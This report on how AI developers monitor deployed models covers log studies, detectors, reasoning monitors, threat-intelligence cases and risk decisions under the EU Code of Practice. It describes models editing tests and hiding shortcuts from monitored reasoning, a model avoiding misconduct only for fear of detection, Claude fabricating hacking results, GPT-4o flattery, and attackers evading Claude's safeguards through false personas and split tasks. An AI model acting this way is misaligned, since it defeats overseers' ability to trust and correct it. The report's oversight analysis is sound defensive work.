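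| Anthropic, agent autonomy, February 2026 | Claude Code sessions, and nearly a million agent actions through the API | Longest uninterrupted runs rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes in about three months; 0.8% of actions looked irreversible | Conditions for loss of control |
| Stanford University, August 2026 | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | Over half involved delegating consequential tasks; people set the direction in nearly three-quarters | Indirect |
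| METR, early results, August 2026 | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | Newer models appear to save users more time | Indirect, through faster AI research |

Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* converted OpenAI's small percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users the company had claimed that month. The 0.07% comes to about 560,000 people a week, and each 0.15% to about 1.2 million. Some people show more than one sign, so adding these figures together would count them more than once. Windows Central also describes the 560,000 as turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, which goes beyond the estimate. OpenAI counted people whose messages showed possible signs of an emergency, whatever their reason for using ChatGPT.

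OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed definitions of worrying conversations, having outside mental health experts review them, and measuring how often live traffic matched them. The company warns that the numbers could change materially as its methods improve. On a related question, whether one of the model's replies was desirable, clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

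OpenAI used the same measurements to guide an update to GPT-5. It estimates that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies in live traffic by 65% for psychosis and mania, by 65% for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI could not have estimated these reductions from an incident database, which does not record the conversations that went well.

Most of this is not systemic risk in the Code's sense. A bad answer may seriously harm a person in crisis, and developers have good reason to count such cases, but they don't show that a model is strategically distorting a population's beliefs. The disempowerment study is closer to systemic risk because it measured the potential for a conversation to leave someone with false beliefs or with choices that are not really their own, and large-scale manipulation would look the same from the user's side. However, in many such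 conversations the user asks Claude to decide for them, and no one is steering users towards a common goal. Users also rated these conversations more highly than others, so a developer that relied on feedback buttons would be misled.

Of these studies, the one on autonomy is the most directly useful for risk assessment because it shows how much people entrust to agents. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. If a developer's safety case assumes that a person approves each step, the developer can use its logs to check whether that is still true, but not to find out what an agent would do with the extra freedom if its goals conflicted with its user's. The figures are about a year old and probably understate how long agents now work alone.

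### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

For the most serious risks, developers want to find individual dangerous conversations as well as estimate how common they are. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would flag about 90 dangerous conversations and 10,000 harmless ones.

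| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 10,090 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are dangerous. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, reading them all will take about 840 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work. The detector also misses ten dangerous conversations. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

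False alarms can also distort published estimates. If a detector flags 0.07% of users, and it wrongly flags 0.05% of those who show no real signs, about five-sevenths of the flagged users are false alarms. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but readers cannot tell because its announcement does not give the detector's error rates.

Developers reduce the burden by checking in layers. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen everything in real time, slower and more thorough models that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and other monitors that periodically go through stored logs. In the example, if a second detector keeps 90% of the real cases and clears 99% of the false alarms, reviewers have about 181 conversations to read, of which 81 are dangerous, but nine more real cases are missed. The improvement depends on the two detectors making different mistakes, and both may miss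 a cleverly disguised request or flag a chemistry teacher's worksheet.

Reviewers can measure false alarms by reading some of the flags. Missed cases are much harder to measure because, in this example, they are ten conversations among the nearly 10 million that the detector passed. Developers can estimate how many cases the detector misses by using known test traffic, such as a bug bounty's, but the estimate will be too optimistic if real attackers are more careful than the testers.

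### Why a clean sample proves little about rare harm

Developers can also read a random sample of conversations instead of relying on a detector. The 3/*n* bound for clean tests before release applies here too. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no dangerous case, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1% (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05), or 10,000 of the 10 million conversations. This is useful for a widespread problem such as flattery, but not for detecting the 100 dangerous conversations in the example. A random sample of 3,000 would contain none of them 97% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including even one, the developer would need to examine about 300,000 conversations, and somebody would still have to recognise the dangerous one.

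For the same reason, the large privacy-preserving studies cannot settle questions about weapons. At the rate in the example, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain two or three dangerous ones, and Clio would fold them into a larger group or drop them for being too few. A developer could truthfully report that such a study found no pathogen-related misuse, but that result describes only common behaviour, and the AI Office should not accept it as evidence about rare behaviour.

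A developer can find more cases of dangerous use for the same effort by sampling some accounts more heavily than others. It might read one conversation in ten from accounts that ask about virology and one in 100,000 from the rest, then weight the results to estimate the overall rate. This helps only if dangerous users are more common among the accounts it samples heavily.

### Reading a model's hidden reasoning

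With AI agents, the dangerous step may come from the model rather than the user. Developers can look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, which they can read even though they often hide it from customers. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent edits the test instead of fixing the program. The record of its actions shows only that a file changed, but in its reasoning the agent may have written that the real repair was too hard and that nobody would check. A second model can read both the actions and the reasoning as the agent works, and alert a person or halt the task. Google says it monitors the reasoning and actions of Gemini 4 Argon so that it can stop the model when necessary, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet*.

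A model's reasoning can also reveal motives that its actions don't show. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of Google's safety report on the model, quotes Argon deciding not to hijack a compiler, the program that turns source code into software. Its stated reason was that it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Monitoring only the actions would have recorded good behaviour, without showing that this behaviour may have depended on Argon expecting people to find out.

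The method works only if the model keeps describing what it is doing in its written reasoning, and training can easily change that. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results. If the reward also depends on how the reasoning reads, a model that takes forbidden shortcuts can score better either by giving them up or by leaving them out of its reasoning.

In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly been applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If Google had looked only at the reasoning, it would have seen a large improvement and missed more than a third of the shortcuts.

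Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The rule is sensible, but a company cannot easily be sure it has followed it, since this penalty was applied by mistake. The AI Office would find this even harder to check, and it would need to know how a developer trained a model before deciding how far to trust reasoning that shows no sign of a problem. A signatory that relies on this kind of monitoring could report any training that might have affected the reasoning, and how often its monitor detects shortcuts that investigators have identified from the model's actions alone.

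According to thezvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and although the model can often defeat monitoring when it has an incentive to, doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. A model that needs to write out its steps to plan a complicated cyberattack will have difficulty keeping the plan out of its written reasoning, but it may need no written reasoning for a simple act such as deleting a log file. Monitoring reasoning is therefore probably better at catching complicated schemes than simple ones, at least until models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

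### Privacy law and customers without logs

EU data protection law does not apply to truly anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to anonymize findings from their logs before sharing them. Anthropic assesses the data it releases against three criteria from the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines. The data must not single out one person, allow anyone to match it to other information about that person, or support a specific conclusion about them.

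Those conditions suit research on users as a group but conflict with the search for dangerous individuals. If a developer finds someone working on a weapon, it needs to know which account to investigate. So it has to keep identifiable records for safety work, justify keeping them, and restrict who can see them. It also has to decide how long to store other users' conversations in case a later investigation needs them.

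Anonymising logs is difficult too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations they targeted in a local copy of Clio. They argue that only a system with formal privacy guarantees, such as Urania, would be adequate. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against the live system. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the results Anthropic published in August 2026. They identified no one, but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users in a group substantially, which will protect privacy but hide even more of the unusual behaviour from outside researchers.

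Businesses with sensitive data can sign zero-retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep their conversations and so has no logs to analyse. Tamkin and colleagues excluded these customers even from safety investigations, and left all business customers out of their published results. The outside studies of August 2026 likewise used no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, and the Claude Code sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The public evidence therefore badly under-represents the companies that give AI agents access to payment systems and industrial equipment.

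A developer could still check zero-retention traffic as it passes through, using a classifier that blocks dangerous requests immediately and records only how often it does so. This would give the AI Office a rate of blocked requests for customers it otherwise knows nothing about. But without the text, nobody could later check whether the blocked requests were dangerous, and when a danger is rare, most of them would not be.

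### Letting outsiders check the figures

Almost every number in this field comes from the company whose model it describes, though outsiders can see some trends. Dai and colleagues point to an analysis of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, in which accounts of using the chatbot for therapy or companionship appeared to increase substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Researchers could have spotted this almost as it happened, but not worked out what share of users it involved, because only OpenAI knew how many people were using ChatGPT and for what.

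Anthropic's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR is the most substantial attempt so far to let outside researchers study a developer's usage logs. The researchers wrote their own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per team. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the conversations. The teams could publish unflattering results, and Anthropic could object to a publication only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidential business information or accuracy.

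Because the researchers could not read the conversations, they could not easily tell when Claude had misunderstood a question. They first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. But people use Claude differently, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on real conversations with Claude. Anthropic removed the results of one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

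Anthropic also removed or edited some groups before handing over the results. These made up less than 5% of the groups and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers why it had withheld each one. Some described how users had got round Claude's safeguards. Not publishing such methods is reasonable, but they are the most relevant part of the data for assessing systemic risk, so the AI Office could ask to see them in confidence.

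A more fundamental limit of the pilot is that outsiders could ask new questions but could not check Anthropic's earlier findings. Anthropic drew the samples, ran the system and reviewed the output. In a proper check, an independent team would draw its own sample under confidentiality, read enough of the conversations to measure the detector's errors, and recalculate the published rate. Developers could start, without giving anyone access, by publishing the sample size, the definition, the detector's error rates and a margin of error with every estimate.

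CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data. With this access, METR could find out how a published rate was calculated and whether Anthropic left out less flattering figures, but only for as long as Anthropic allows the arrangement to continue.

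## Tracing misuse through accounts, malware, public forums and downstream companies

A developer's logs show what someone asked a model to do, but usually not who that person was or what they did with the answer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI therefore employ threat intelligence teams to follow suspicious activity beyond the logs. All three publish some of their cases in threat reports.

### From a first clue to a public report

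An investigation can start when a company's classifier flags an account, or when a victim, journalist or security firm sends a tip. A single conversation rarely shows whether someone is misusing the model, since security engineers ask for help with break-in techniques as part of their job. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) therefore describes an approach based on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges.

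Investigators next look for other accounts run by the same people, which may share payment details, working hours or pieces of text. They also search outside the service, for example to see whether a fake article was published or whether a company named in the logs was hacked. If the evidence supports their suspicion, the developer bans the accounts, warns victims and the authorities, and improves its detectors. It may then publish the case.

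In practice these steps overlap. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. An early ban limits the damage, but it also warns the operators and may end the investigators' best chance to observe them.

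### Three cases compared

Two cases from the autumn of 2026 began with different clues. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed mainly at influencing opinion on the US-Iran war. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in November, covers a server on which AI agents wrote and launched attacks on websites.

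| | Espionage with Claude | Influence campaigns with ChatGPT | Automated attack server |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clue or main lead | Sustained activity on the developer's service | Operators' reports to their bosses, written with ChatGPT | A server that the attacker had left exposed |
| Known scale | About 30 targets | A fake Russian-run research centre; seven fake journalists with nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | One system connected to several AI models |
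| Confirmed effect | A handful of successful break-ins | Articles in real media, official denials and comments by politicians | Data stolen from victims |
| Still unknown | What the group did without Claude | Who was ultimately behind either campaign | Who ran the server |

Anthropic could not count the successful break-ins from its logs alone, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as when it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic's figure of 80–90% for Claude's share of the tactical work is a rough estimate, inferred from the pace and volume of requests. There were signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, which Anthropic could not follow unless they also used Claude.

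OpenAI had to deal with exaggerated claims by the operators of fake news campaigns. Their reports used misleading calculations to inflate their success, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* adds that the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI could not corroborate all of their claims.

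Some of the claims proved accurate. The Russians said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event. A Polish news story about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry for people who profess support for Bandera.

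OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on the Breakout Scale, which grades the reach of influence operations from 1 to 6 (Il Tempo, *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*). These grades describe the campaigns as a whole, and ChatGPT's contribution was probably much smaller. The Russians used it mostly to write reports for their superiors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced much of the fake research centre's material themselves. To judge how much the model increased the risk of manipulation, the AI Office would need to know what the campaign could have achieved without it, which this case does not show.

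Publishing the findings lets outsiders check some of them. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists at one outlet, Middle East Monitor, which later removed their pages, according to Mediafax's *Dezinformare cu ajutorul ChatGPT*. But nobody outside OpenAI can check the ChatGPT conversations in the same way.

Google's case provides better evidence of intent, because the attacker's notes were on the server. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) mentions a comment in Russian that labelled a set of AI access keys as being for a pilot of automatic attacks. Google had not previously seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without a person in the loop. In the espionage case a year earlier, people had still approved the main steps. The server was connected to several commercial models and to others running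 locally. The keys could help each commercial developer find the account involved, but the local models had no accounts to trace.

### Stolen accounts

An attacker can also hide by using somebody else's account. Software usually connects to a hosted model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, with requests mixed in with the real customers' traffic. The suspicious-looking account then belongs to a victim, and the developer may have to cut off a legitimate business to stop the attack.

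The victim may notice the misuse first because it gets the bill. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled cases in 2026 in which fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day. An attacker who uses many keys, each only a little, is much less likely to stand out.

An operation is also harder to trace when attackers switch between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of their work. A developer that finds only a harmless-looking translation request may be seeing one part of a campaign whose other parts are in a competitor's logs.

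### Why published cases are a biased sample

A case becomes public only if the developer catches it and chooses to publish it. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report are not typical misuse, because it picked the most notable and novel ones.

The first of these filters selects for careless operators. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on covert campaigns. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes accounts that had it polish similar reports, and the Russians did the same in the October case. Teams that write their own reports are harder to find, so these cases don't show that influence operators generally share theirs with ChatGPT.

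Statistics from banned accounts also depend on which accounts the detectors catch. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The true share among all malicious accounts could be well above or below that. For example, suppose only half of all malicious accounts wrote attack tools, and Anthropic caught 40% of those but only 20% of the others. Accounts that wrote attack tools would then make up two-thirds of the banned accounts (0.20 / 0.30), close to the published figure.

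Commercial interests can affect what developers publish, so accurate threat reports may still give a distorted picture of misuse as a whole. Threat reports are publicity for the developer's vigilance, and they can also embarrass competitors. Anthropic's September report accused two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*). In June, OpenAI published details of a Chinese-origin campaign that had targeted OpenAI itself, even though it found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

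The absence of cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period the September report covers, and it cites the strong safeguards on Mythos as an explanation. But attackers may also have preferred cheaper models, or the detectors may have missed them. To make their reports more informative, developers could tell the AI Office in confidence how many investigations they opened, confirmed and left unpublished for each type of risk.

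### Malware, repositories, forums and social media

Outside evidence can reveal misuse that a developer's own detectors missed, but how strongly it links the misuse to a particular model varies greatly.

Malware that contacts a model while it runs is among the strongest evidence of misuse, because its code has to contain instructions for the model and a way to reach it. In 2025 the security company SentinelOne searched malware collections for such traces and found MalTerminal, a program that called OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack. Ukraine's computer emergency team had better evidence of real use in July 2025, when it analysed LameHug, malware emailed to Ukrainian officials. LameHug sent requests through Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Alibaba would not have seen those requests, but the hosting service could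 have.

Investigators can correctly identify the model that malware uses and still be wrong about who made the malware. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, ransomware designed to use a self-hosted copy of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. ESET had identified the model correctly, but researchers at New York University then explained that PromptLock was their own proof of concept, not part of a criminal campaign.

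The link between malware and a model is much weaker when the model helped write the malware but the finished program does not call it. AI-written code may have a recognisable style, but several models can produce the same style. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to modify its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic could connect the changes to Claude because it had the group's conversations. An analyst with only the malware could probably have shown that the versions were related, but not that Claude had rewritten them.

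Public code repositories are better at showing which tools are available than who is using them. Several attackers have adopted open-source programs that let AI agents carry out security tests. According to Help Net Security, the FBI warned in November that attackers had used one of these programs since at least August against organisations in sectors including healthcare and energy. Such a program may work with many models, so finding it on a victim's network does not identify the model. Repositories also contain many false leads. After the official patches for two flaws in PHP, a language used to build websites, came out on 21 October 2026, hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online, and counting them as new attack capabilities would have badly overestimated the danger.

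Criminal forums can reveal demand and prices, but sellers lie. Anthropic investigated a group that offered cheap access to Claude while secretly sending customers' requests to a different model and stealing their login details. The buyers did not know which model they were using, so adverts and satisfied reviews are not reliable evidence of which model a service runs. A forum post is best treated as a lead to the accounts, keys or software behind it.

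Social media can show how far a campaign spread, which the developer's logs cannot. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), an inquiry into ChatGPT accounts led to a much larger operation that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community. OpenAI concluded that its models had helped create the promotional posts but not the institute's website, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. An outsider who saw only the posts and the website could not have told with any confidence which of them the models had helped create. Public numbers were still useful for measuring reach, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* found that most of the posts attracted few views.

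### Open-weight models

A developer can look for the account that matches a trace of misuse if the model is hosted. An open-weight model running on a private computer has no such account, so investigators may have only the public evidence, and the developer cannot ban the user or recall the copy.

The parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November 2026. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the released model was still far more capable. Someone could also train a downloaded copy on the missing material without Moonshot knowing.

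Moonshot and others can still observe several things:

- **Downloads.** Hosting sites such as Hugging Face publish download counts. These show roughly how much interest there is in a model, but one company's automated systems may download it hundreds of times, while a single download can supply a thousand private machines.
- **Modified copies.** People who publish altered versions often name the original model and advertise what they changed. Evaluators can run the hacking test on these copies. If one scored 90%, they would know that the precaution had failed for anyone able to download it. They would not find copies that people kept private.
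- **Hosting companies' data.** Cloud companies that run the model for customers can count requests, investigate accounts and ban them. This covers more of the use when a model is too large for ordinary computers. A careful attacker can still rent bare servers and run the model there, so that the cloud company sees computing time but not conversations.
- **Watermarks.** A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output that can help identify where a text came from.

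In one common kind of text watermark, the generating software uses a secret rule to divide the possible next words into two halves, and slightly favours one half. Someone who knows the rule can count the favoured words. An unwatermarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7 (√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5)). A text with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that average, which would almost never happen by chance.

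Watermarking works well when the developer runs the model. With an open-weight model, the user controls the software that chooses the words and can switch the watermark off. A developer can try to train the watermark into the model's parameters, but further training may weaken it, and rewriting the text can remove it. A watermark may therefore catch careless users, but text without one may still have come from the model.

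Of these four, testing modified copies is probably the most informative about systemic risk, because a developer doesn't have to wait for an attack to measure what people can now do with the model. It also doesn't require access to anyone's private conversations.

### Reports from companies that build on a model

No single company sees every sign of an incident, as Sidhu and colleagues stress, but a developer can use its contracts to gather more of them. If the software firm behind the water company's pump agent uses a hosted model, its contract could require it to:

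- report serious incidents and near misses within a fixed number of days, naming the model version
- keep relevant logs for a set period, such as 90 days
- tell the developer promptly about stolen API keys
- give its own customers a way to report problems, and pass those reports on

The developer of a hosted model can enforce these terms by suspending access. The December 2024 draft of the Code included a target for reports from licensees. Open-weight licences can also impose duties on commercial users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, a 2025 model, requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. A similar clause could require large users to report incidents. But criminals would ignore it, and to enforce it against a company, the developer would have to discover that the company was using the model and had broken the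 terms, and then sue.

Privacy is a serious concern with these reports, because a company that makes software for hospitals cannot simply send patients' conversations to a model developer. Most first reports can leave conversations out, because the model version, the time, the type of harm and the tools involved are often enough to show whether several customers have the same problem. If the developer needs specific records, it can then ask for them, with names removed and a legal basis for sharing.

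Cost is a stronger objection to regular usage reports than to incident reports. A firm with five employees may have no one to classify thousands of conversations every month, but it can report that its agent burned out a pump. Small firms therefore shouldn't all be exempt. Reporting duties should depend mainly on what the product can affect, because a small firm whose software controls industrial equipment may have more to report than a large firm that writes advertisements.

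Trade secrets are the hardest problem, because model developers also sell applications and may compete with their customers. Detailed logs could reveal how a customer's product works or which markets are growing. The contract could restrict the reports to the developer's safety staff, or the customer could send the sensitive parts directly to the AI Office. Customers also need assurance that the developer will not suspend them for reporting a problem in good faith.

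## How monitoring evidence changes a risk decision

Suppose an AI company finds that a hacking group has got past a model's safeguards. The company must then decide how much this raises the estimated risk, and whether it can keep offering the model as it does now. Measures 3.4, 4.1 and 4.2 of the final Code set out these decisions, which use the evidence that signatories gather under Measure 3.5.

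### From a finding to a restriction

Under Measure 3.4 of the *Code of Practice*, signatories estimate how likely each systemic risk is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. They can use a single word such as "moderate", a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high impact", or ranges of probability and of damage in euros. The format affects how easily monitoring evidence can change the estimate. A developer can keep a rating of "moderate" even as evidence of greater risk accumulates, but if it gave a probability of "1–3% a year", it has to explain why that range still fits.

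Signatories then compare the risk with their tiers under Measure 4.1, allowing for a safety margin. This comparison is awkward because tiers mainly describe a model's capabilities, while monitoring often shows how people have used it. The hacking group has not made the model more capable, so the model stays in the same tier, but the safeguards that the developer expected to hold at that tier failed. The Code lets developers include risk estimates and propensities in their tiers, which would make such a finding count directly in the comparison. A developer whose tiers cover only capabilities should separately record how much misuse it would tolerate.

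The Code tells signatories to consider how accurate similar assessments have been, so the safety margin should also depend on that record. If outsiders have twice shown that a developer's hacking tests missed half of what its models could do, the next model needs a wider margin even if its own test results look fine.

If a risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to deal with it before proceeding by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary, adding safeguards, and then assessing the risk again. These options are much weaker for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The developer therefore has good reason to use a wider safety margin before release.

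Developers can decide in advance how to respond to monitoring evidence. METR's example framework, written for an imaginary company, sets safeguards for its sample cyber tier. Once a model reaches the tier, the company must verify the identity of customers who want the model's advanced hacking abilities and protect the model's parameters from most would-be thieves. If a public contest shows that a released model has reached the tier, staff already know which safeguards to apply. METR warns that the sample safeguards may not be sufficient.

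Monitoring can also justify relaxing a restriction. As one safeguard, the Code suggests giving a model to vetted users first, then widening access gradually as monitoring results come in.

### When a Model Report needs an update

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Measure 7.6 gives five examples:

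- A condition has occurred that the signatory itself had listed as one that would invalidate its reasoning.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or are about to, for instance because of further training or new tools.
- People's use of the model, or the products that contain it, have changed materially or are about to.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
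- New developments suggest that the risk assessment was materially wrong, or have made much better tests available.

The words "or a similar one" extend the duty to other companies' accidents. For example, after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, another company with a comparable model might have had grounds to reconsider its own report.

A failed safeguard could count under the last example on the list, but the list doesn't name it explicitly. A developer can remove the doubt by including it among its own conditions. "A universal biology jailbreak that we cannot block within a week" would be a useful condition because everyone could tell whether it had occurred.

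The time limits vary with the reason for the update.

| Situation | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Monitoring or an incident gives grounds for an update | "A reasonable amount of time" after the signatory learns of them |
| A deliberate change to the model triggers the update | Before the changed model goes on the market |
| The model is among the signatory's most capable on the market | At least every six months |
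| The signatory has confirmed an update | Five business days to give the AI Office access |
| The signatory needs longer to supply a report or update | Up to 15 more business days, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report |

The six-month rule does not apply if the model has not changed, if it qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model will replace it at the top of the range within a month.

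The Code sets no definite deadline for responding to monitoring evidence. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but could take months to reconsider in writing whether the model's risks are still acceptable. Measure 4.2 forbids a signatory to proceed with a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable, but a signatory that is slow to reach that judgement can postpone the restriction.

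### Turning a finding into a probability

Most findings are ambiguous, so a developer needs a way to decide how far one should change its mind. Bayes' rule does this with odds:

odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is if the harmful use is occurring than if it isn't. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a criminal group is using its model to attack hospitals, which is odds of 1 to 99. Investigators then find a cluster of accounts with suspicious requests. They estimate a 50% chance of seeing such a cluster if the group were active and a 5% chance if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Multiplying the original odds by 10 gives new odds of 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%.

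The attack is still unlikely, and whether a 9% chance justifies action depends on how much harm the attack would do. Suppose the developer can limit the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers while it investigates. This would cost €20 million in lost business and refunds, and would prevent half the damage if the group is real.

| | Severe harm: €1 billion | Mild harm: €100,000 |
|---|---|---|
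| Expected saving at 1% | €5 million | €500 |
| Expected saving at 9% | about €46 million | about €4,600 |
| Limit access for €20 million? | Yes, after the finding | No |

For the severe harm, the restriction becomes worthwhile at a probability of 4%, so the finding changes the decision. The developer should limit access at once, preserve any logs it would otherwise delete, and start updating its Model Report. For the mild harm, the restriction would not be worthwhile even if the harm were certain, but the developer could still pay an analyst to spend a few hours reading a larger sample of the conversations. Nobody should take the euro figures too literally, particularly where lives are at stake, but they show why the same probability can justify very different responses.

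Further evidence may reverse the decision. Suppose investigators then search for victims and find none. They think this would happen 20% of the time if the group were active and 95% of the time if it were not. The ratio of these two figures, about 0.21, lowers the probability that the group is active from 9% to about 2%. That is below the 4% threshold, so the developer could lift the restriction.

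The result depends heavily on the starting odds. With starting odds of 1 to 999, the suspicious accounts would have raised the probability to only about 1%, while with odds of 1 to 9 they would have raised it to 53%. A developer under commercial pressure may be tempted to choose convenient odds after seeing the finding, so it should record the odds and its reasons beforehand, where the AI Office can check them.

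Likelihood ratios are often guesses, but developers can improve them with known test traffic and samples of past alerts. Developers cannot simply multiply the ratios for two findings if both come from methods with the same blind spot.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users shows what can go wrong when different kinds of evidence conflict. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. It described the evidence in a review published that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

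| Evidence | What it indicated | What it actually measured |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests before release | The update generally looked good | Mainly skills and known safety problems; no release test tracked flattery |
| Trial users' ratings | People liked the new version | Immediate approval |
| Expert testers | Some thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off | Tone and judgement in actual conversations, though they did not specifically report flattery |
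| Public complaints after release | The model praised bad and even dangerous ideas | Behaviour in real use, with examples that other people could read and try |

OpenAI relied on the favourable tests and ratings and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The expert testers had been right, though vague. The public complaints were also right, and they were specific.

The offline tests did not measure whether the model was dangerously flattering. If a model would pass a test equally often whether or not it was, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass should not change the estimate of risk. Many people enjoy flattery, so a flattering model was at least as likely as a candid one to get high ratings from trial users. OpenAI counted those ratings in the update's favour, but as evidence of safety they should have counted slightly against it, or not at all.

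OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and concluded that this had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Favourable ratings from trial users were therefore a poor test of the update, because training had already pushed the model towards winning that kind of approval.

The complaints were persuasive because people posted conversations, so OpenAI could examine the behaviour directly. The number of complaints alone would have been weaker evidence, because angry users are much more likely to post than satisfied ones. The evidence became clear within a weekend. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

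This is encouraging for problems that ordinary users can see, but users are unlikely to report successful manipulation or secret work on a weapon. For such risks, a developer cannot wait for public reports to show that its tests were wrong, and its best warning may come from a few expert testers who feel that something is wrong.

OpenAI seems to have accepted this. It promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the ratings looked good. That promise is easy to keep until testers' unease threatens a release the company badly wants.

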